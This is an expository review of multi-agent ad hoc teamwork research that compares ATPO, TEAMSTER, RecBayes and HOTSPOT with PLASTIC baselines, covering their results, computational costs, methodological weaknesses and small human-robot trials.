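The better evidence comes from gridworld, ISR, Pentagon and the two versions of pursuit with an unknown task, where ATPO beat Random-Picker by between 22 and 47 points. Pursuit with both parts unknown is the only domain that varies the task and the teammate together, combining four ways to corner the prey with two kinds of partner. One partner takes the shortest path to its nearest capture position, and the other accounts for the ad hoc agent's position when planning its route. ATPO came within two points of the agent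 that knew both the task and the teammate. Most of what it identified was probably the capture formation, though, because Random-Picker reached 81 when only the partner was unknown, so the two partners evidently need much the same help.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested larger libraries only in gridworld, going from 2 models to 32 with 32 trials at each size. The score fell gradually but stayed above 70%. If every trial ended in success, a score of 70% would mean taking about 32 steps to finish a task that the informed agent finishes in 5, so an agent near that level still helps, but slowly.

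### What a library costs

Before ATPO can join a team, someone has to write each of its models and solve it by computer. In the RecBayes preprint, Ribeiro and colleagues later described ATPO as relying on human experts to build its models. They solved the models with Perseus, which approximates the best policy by computing values at a random sample of beliefs, usually 5,000. A gridworld model took 41 minutes on average to solve. A CIT model took almost 12 hours, after nearly an hour of setup, and the CIT library has three models.

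ATPO is limited more by the size of each model than by the number of models. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that its computation grows only in proportion to the number of models, whereas it grows exponentially in interactive POMDPs, an older framework that includes the possible teammates in the state. Two agents on a map of 70 cells are enough to produce the 4,831 states of CIT if they can't share a cell (70 × 69, plus an end state), and a third agent would raise the total above 328,000. Ribeiro accepts that neither the solver nor the exact Bayesian update can handle very large or continuous worlds. RecBayes addresses this limit with neural networks.

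### What averaging gives up

The POMDP planner of Melo and Sardinha (2016) could choose an action to identify the task. ATPO can't, because each policy in its library is the best one for an agent that already knows which model is true and so gains nothing by testing which one is.

Suppose the team wants either the left door or the right one. Going to the correct door earns 10 and going to the wrong one loses 10. The agent can first step into a corner to see where its teammate is heading, which reduces its reward by 1. An agent that knows the task has no reason to do this, so neither library policy includes the step, and no average of the two can include it either. When the two tasks are equally likely, ATPO in effect picks a door at random, for an expected reward of 0, while looking first would earn 9.

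ATPO takes actions to learn about the state. In the power plant, the robot can ask the person where either of them is. A policy in the library may include that question because knowing the location is useful whichever model is true. The answer may also reveal something about the task, but ATPO never asks for that reason.

The alternative, merging the three CIT models into one with the identity of the model hidden, would produce a POMDP with 14,493 states, and Perseus already needs half a day to solve one a third that size. Separate models are also easier to extend, since adding a task requires solving only one new POMDP. Given how long solving takes, averaging is a reasonable compromise, but it will do worst where an agent can get useful evidence only by seeking it out.

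The other loss since 2016 is that teammates no longer adapt to what the ad hoc agent has recently done. In BOPA and ATPO, they follow a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, and nobody joins or leaves the team. A teammate can still react to where the ad hoc agent is standing, as the route-planning predator does. But it doesn't change its behavior after the agent has gotten in its way twice, or leave more of the work to an agent that has proved reliable. People do both, and when a person changes habits halfway through a job, the transition probabilities in the matching model become slightly wrong.

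One could include some of the teammate's memory in the state, but this would make the model much larger. GAIPS, the Lisbon research group, also lists a separate 2021 paper by Pedro M. Santos, Ribeiro, Sardinha and Melo on teammates whose behaviour changes. It appeared at the same conference as BOPA, but ATPO, two years later, still assumes that the teammates' policy never changes.

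## Learned models, larger worlds and human partners

People have to write every model in BOPA's and ATPO's libraries. An agent that has already worked with several teams could instead build a library from that experience. Samuel Barrett, Peter Stone and colleagues had taken this approach in PLASTIC, a pair of algorithms that the Lisbon group treated as the main method to outperform.

In PLASTIC-Model, the designer supplies a model of the world and a policy for each team the agent might meet. It is a later version of the method that Melo and Sardinha compared with their online learner. When the teammates take joint action $a^{-\alpha}$ in state $x$, the agent updates its belief about which team it has joined:

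$$p_{t+1}(k) \propto (1-\eta\,\ell_k)\;p_t(k), \qquad \ell_k = 1-\pi^{-\alpha}_k(a^{-\alpha}\mid x)$$

The loss $\ell_k$ is the total probability that model $k$ assigned to actions the teammates didn't take, and $\eta$ limits the effect of one bad prediction.

PLASTIC-Policy needs no model of the world. For each past team, it keeps a learned model of the team's behaviour and a policy, trained by trial and error, for working with that team. In *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Robot Soccer*, Barrett and Stone likewise reused policies learned with past teammates. However, each policy mixes knowledge of the team with knowledge of the world. Ribeiro explains that an agent that has worked with team A in one environment and team B in another has to start from scratch if it meets team A in team B's environment.

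### TEAMSTER: one world model, many team models

TEAMSTER (2023) learns about the world and the team separately. Two neural networks predict the next state and the reward from the current state and all the agents' actions. The agent keeps training these networks with every team. A separate model for each team predicts the teammates' actions, so when the agent joins a new team, it only has to learn how that team behaves.

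At each step, TEAMSTER takes the most likely team under PLASTIC's update and plans with UCT, a search method that simulates many possible futures. In each simulation, the team model predicts the teammates' moves and the environment model predicts the resulting states and rewards. UCT runs more simulations of actions that have done well or have rarely been tried. In the pursuit domain, Ribeiro allowed 100 simulations per move, each looking up to five steps ahead. After acting, TEAMSTER updates its belief, the environment model and a new team model for its current teammates. Planning against the whole belief instead of the most likely team made the search much larger but barely improved the results.

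Ribeiro tested TEAMSTER in pursuit and on the NTU, ISR and Pentagon maps, where three or four agents must each reach an exit. Every domain had three hand-written teams. The agents learned to work with one team after another, and after each stage Ribeiro measured their scores with all three. PLASTIC-Model had exact models of the world and of the teams in its initial library, so it served as an approximate upper bound. The other comparisons were the original teammate, random play, and agents that had to learn only the world or only the teams. Each agent had eight trials per team in each domain. These are some of the average scores, with teams 1, 2 and 3 in order:

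| Domain and stage | PLASTIC-Policy | TEAMSTER | PLASTIC-Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, after learning team 1 | 90.3 / 82.1 / 79.3 | 92.7 / 91.5 / 89.9 | 93.5 / 84.3 / 88.9 |
| Pursuit, after all three | 84.8 / 86.4 / 76.8 | 91.2 / 94.6 / 93.1 | 94.5 / 94.3 / 94.9 |
| Pentagon, after learning team 1 | 80.3 / 81.5 / 76.5 | 83.5 / 84.3 / 91.0 | 91.1 / 82.7 / 91.7 |
| Pentagon, after all three | 90.9 / 89.0 / 91.4 | 83.8 / 82.8 / 87.6 | 91.5 / 84.1 / 91.2 |

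PLASTIC-Policy took about twice as many steps as TEAMSTER with the two unfamiliar pursuit teams, assuming that finishing earns 100 points and each step loses one, as in the ATPO navigation tests. In Pentagon, however, PLASTIC-Policy was ahead with every team by the end. Both finished at about 93 in ISR, and every trained agent scored at least 97 in NTU. Ribeiro's conclusion that TEAMSTER is more robust therefore rests mainly on the pursuit results.

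TEAMSTER's advantage there is mostly that it learns faster. In a longer pursuit experiment with a mixed team, it seemed to be ahead for the first 3,000 steps, but PLASTIC-Policy then caught up and all the agents ended at the same level. TEAMSTER generally did better when the grid grew from 5×5 to 10×10, where PLASTIC-Policy sometimes did worse than random play.

TEAMSTER must observe the full state, every teammate's action and a reward. Ribeiro treats learning the environment model as task identification, but the agent does this by learning from rewards what counts as success. The tests varied the team and, in one case, the size of the grid, while the kind of goal stayed the same within each domain. They therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent can infer a hidden task from its teammates' behaviour.

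### RecBayes: learning to identify the task and team

RecBayes (2026) works under the same conditions as ATPO. Ribeiro and colleagues train a neural network to produce the belief directly, rather than calculating it from hand-written probabilities as in ATPO.

The agent first practises with each known task-and-team pair, recording its own observations and actions. Each recording, or trajectory $\tau$, carries the label $k$ of the pair that produced it. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, reads the trajectory and outputs a probability for each pair. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, training reduces the loss

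$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \ln \hat p_\theta(k_b \mid \tau_b)$$

which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. (The published pseudocode has a formula without the labels. Minimising that would only teach the network to be confident, so it is presumably a misprint.) With enough data and a flexible enough network, the lowest loss comes from outputting the true probability of each pair given the trajectory. The agent then uses these probabilities to average its trained policies, as ATPO does.

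The training data has a problem, though this is an inference from the algorithm and not a published criticism. When the agent practises with pair $k$, it follows the policy for pair $k$, so its own actions are evidence of the label. Suppose it always approaches an apple from the north in task 1 and from the south in task 2. The network can learn that approaching from the south means task 2, without using any evidence from the teammates. In a real trial, an undecided agent might start to approach from the south by chance, raise its probability for task 2 and become more likely to continue that way. ATPO doesn't have this problem, because the probability of its own action cancels out of Bayes' rule. Letting the agent sometimes follow the wrong policy during training would help to prevent the problem.

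Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in level-based foraging, where agents gather around apples to pick them up together, and in predator-prey. The 7×7 grids had 117,649 states and the 10×10 grids had 970,200, about 200 times as many as ATPO's largest problem. The agent saw a 5×5 window around itself, about half of the smaller grid and a quarter of the larger.

Each task specified which side of the target each team member had to approach from, except for one extra task that left this open. The three scripted teams used different strategies. Greedy agents headed for the nearest target and ignored obstacles. Teammate-aware agents chose the most valuable target, or the prey closest to all the predators, and avoided collisions on the way. Agents using "probabilistic destinations" encircled the target. Each experiment had 16 trials, and the learning agents repeated it with three separately trained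 sets of networks.

The table gives the average number of steps to finish. In cells with two numbers, the first is for policies trained with PPO, which learns by trial and error without a world model, and the second is for policies trained with DreamerV3, which learns one.

| Domain and what was unknown | Original teammate | Trained agent told the answer | RecBayes | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
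| Foraging 7×7, task | 6.9 | 7.6 / 8.1 | 13.0 / 15.4 | 223 |
| Foraging 7×7, team | 8.6 | 7.7 / 7.3 | 8.9 / 10.2 | 86 |
| Predator-prey 7×7, task | 9.6 | 11.2 / 9.8 | 21.4 / 17.3 | 271 |
| Predator-prey 7×7, team | 16.7 | 10.2 / 10.1 | 10.7 / 10.6 | 120 |
| Foraging 10×10, task | 9.3 | 33.7 / 21.5 | 66.5 / 33.9 | 412 |
| Foraging 10×10, team | 11.5 | 15.7 / 15.2 | 19.3 / 25.9 | 230 |
| Predator-prey 10×10, task | 12.1 | 17.5 / 16.3 | 78.7 / 59.4 | 458 |
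| Predator-prey 10×10, team | 42.2 | 31.8 / 20.2 | 32.7 / 18.8 | 271 |

Ribeiro and colleagues score random play as 0 and the original teammate as 1, and call anything above 0.9 near optimal. RecBayes reached that level in 21 of 24 cases. As in the ATPO tests, however, an agent can score well on this scale despite large delays. In the larger predator-prey world with an unknown task, RecBayes with PPO policies took more than six times as long as the original teammate and still scored 0.85. An agent with the same kind of policy that knew the task needed only 17.5 steps, so most of the delay came from not knowing the task. In the larger foraging world, the trained policies were slow even when the agent was given the right answer.

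The standard deviation for that predator-prey result was 186 steps, so a few trials must have gone on for hundreds of steps. An agent that kept going to the wrong side of the prey could cause this, but we can't tell from the published averages whether that happened. Ribeiro and colleagues report that the network had identified every pair correctly by the end. As with BOPA, however, beliefs at the end of a successful trial are weak evidence of identification.

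The network identified the task faster and more confidently than it identified the team, yet uncertainty about the team did much less harm than uncertainty about the task. This makes sense if the three teams need similar help, while a mistake about the task sends the agent to the wrong side of the target.

A further test varied both task and team, but RecBayes apparently had to choose only among the task-team pairs used in the separate task and team tests, which is less demanding than facing every team on every task. Four tasks and three teams would give twelve pairs, but the reported total of 12,544 trials fits only seven, and several of the averages match those from pooling the results of those two tests.

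Ribeiro's thesis describes ATLPO, an algorithm very similar to RecBayes. The thesis's averages for all the learning agents match the RecBayes paper's 7×7 results to the second decimal place, but its averages for the random agent do not. In predator-prey with an unknown task, the random agent averaged 51 steps in the thesis and 271 in the paper. The ad hoc agent averaged 21.4 steps in both, which would score 0.71 with the thesis's reference figures but scores 0.95 in the paper.

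In the 2026 paper's title, "without privileged information" means that the agent never sees full states or teammates' actions, even in training. The agent still needs rewards during training and practice with every known pair of team and task. ATLPO trained one policy per pair for 30,000 steps, so at that rate ten teams and ten tasks would require 100 policies and three million steps. Ribeiro acknowledges that ATLPO loses the benefit of TEAMSTER's shared world model, because each policy again combines knowledge of the world with knowledge of one team.

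### Trials with people

In 2021, Ribeiro and colleagues put BOPA on a robot that helped a person with a task. The possible tasks differed in which places on a map were unexplored. A camera covering the small room supplied the full state. They reported that BOPA identified the right task and completed it in optimal or near-optimal time in simulated and live tests.

HOTSPOT (2024) dispenses with the camera. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it for human-robot teams because most research on ad hoc teamwork had involved only artificial agents. A communication module turns speech into information about the person's location and turns the robot's questions into speech. A decision module updates beliefs about the state and the task, much as ATPO does, and then chooses the action with the highest value of

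$$\sum_m p_t(m)\sum_x b_t(x)\Big[(1-\bar H)\,Q_m(x,a) + \bar H\,Q_m^{\text{info}}(x,a)\Big]$$

Here $\bar H$ is the robot's uncertainty about the state, from 0 to 1. $Q_m$ measures how much an action helps to finish task $m$, and $Q_m^{\text{info}}$ measures how much it helps to gather information. The robot therefore tends to gather information when it is uncertain, for example by asking where the person is, and to work on the task when it is confident. ATPO has no term for gathering information, though in both methods any clue to the task is only a by-product of asking about the state.

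For the live test, the group divided their laboratory into five areas and placed three coloured balls in them to represent toxic waste. The person had to pick up each ball and stand still until the robot arrived with a container. Only the person knew which of two possible layouts was in use. The robot estimated its own position from its movements, detected balls in the container with a tag reader and could ask the person for their location.

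Seven members of the laboratory, aged 23 to 42, took part, and two of them did a second trial, making nine trials in total. Ribeiro measured the number of steps needed to identify the layout and to finish the task, the robot's uncertainty, and the accuracy of the speech and location systems. The robot identified the layout and completed the task in every trial, even though the speech recogniser transcribed only 59% of phrases correctly. When a phrase contained the person's location, the system identified the right area 74% of the time. The robot's average uncertainty about the task fell from 1 bit to about 0.2 bits, roughly equivalent to being 97% sure.

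The number of steps in the nine live trials didn't differ significantly from the number in 32 simulated trials, but with so few live trials, a real difference could easily go undetected. The comparison agents ran only in simulation, with a scripted person. The live trials therefore show that the robot can do the job, but not that identifying the task made it more useful to people than a simpler robot.

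A simulated experiment gives some evidence that asking questions saves time. The robot took significantly longer without questions when it didn't know the layout, but there was no significant difference when it knew the layout.

The rules also made the participants easier to model than people usually are, because they had to take turns with the robot, move one area at a time and stand still while holding a ball. Ribeiro names turn-taking as the main limitation. INESC-ID's project aimed to go beyond "one-robot-one-human" interaction, but the BOPA and HOTSPOT trials both paired one robot with one person.

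The group has tested only two algorithms in this line with people, BOPA and HOTSPOT's decision method. It has tested ATPO, TEAMSTER, RecBayes and the 2016 algorithms only with programmed teammates. Ribeiro and colleagues call tests with people the most pressing next step for RecBayes, and say these tests should also measure trust and how smooth the collaboration feels.

### When the real team is not in the library

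The main weakness of a fixed library of models becomes clear with human partners. The probabilities the agent assigns to the models must add up to one, so it can become confident in a wrong model when none of them fits. Suppose two models start out equally likely, and one gives each new observation a probability of 0.02 while the other gives it 0.01. Both predict badly, but after ten observations the odds in favour of the first are 1,024 to 1, so the agent is 99.9% sure of it.

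ATPO calculates how probable each observation was under every model, so a designer could suspect that something is missing if a long run of observations were unusually improbable under all of them. RecBayes's network outputs only relative probabilities, which can't reveal this. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that RecBayes assumes a closed set of known pairs and that human behaviour doesn't come from a finite list.

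The harm from this depends on what the agent gets wrong. The TEAMSTER tests included teams new to the agents, and on the NTU map this made almost no difference. In pursuit, PLASTIC-Model scored 84 with an unfamiliar greedy team despite having a perfect model of the world, while TEAMSTER scored 91 with a learned model. Ribeiro explains that a hand-written team model makes the same definite predictions every time, which misleads the planner if the agent assumes the wrong team. Mistakes about the task probably do more harm, judging by RecBayes's long delays.

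TEAMSTER starts a new team model at every meeting and lets it compete with those in its library. In pursuit, three teammates with four moves each have 64 possible joint moves. An untrained model gives each joint move a probability of about 1/64, so a library model that is only roughly right will usually predict better at first. The new model can take over once it has learned enough. But Ribeiro trained the agents for 5,000 steps with each pursuit team, and a successful hunt takes about ten steps, so the new model is more useful in a long partnership than at a first meeting. The agent can also train it only if it sees the teammates' actions.

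Ribeiro describes three attempts by other groups, all from 2024, to prepare the agent for a wider range of teammates. Arrasy Rahman and colleagues build a small set of teammates chosen to cover many possible behaviours, and use it to generate models similar to new partners. Ravi Hammond and colleagues use symmetry, so that an agent familiar with a partner who always goes left could also recognise one who always goes right. Qi Fang and colleagues train a team model to adapt during the interaction, though their agent still has to see its teammates' actions.

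Generating teammates makes a bad match less likely, but only for the kinds of behaviour the generator can produce. A person who gets distracted, or changes plans to accommodate the robot, may not match any of them. These methods extend an agent's library to cover unfamiliar teammates but not unfamiliar tasks, so the agent can still be confidently wrong about a task that nobody has listed.
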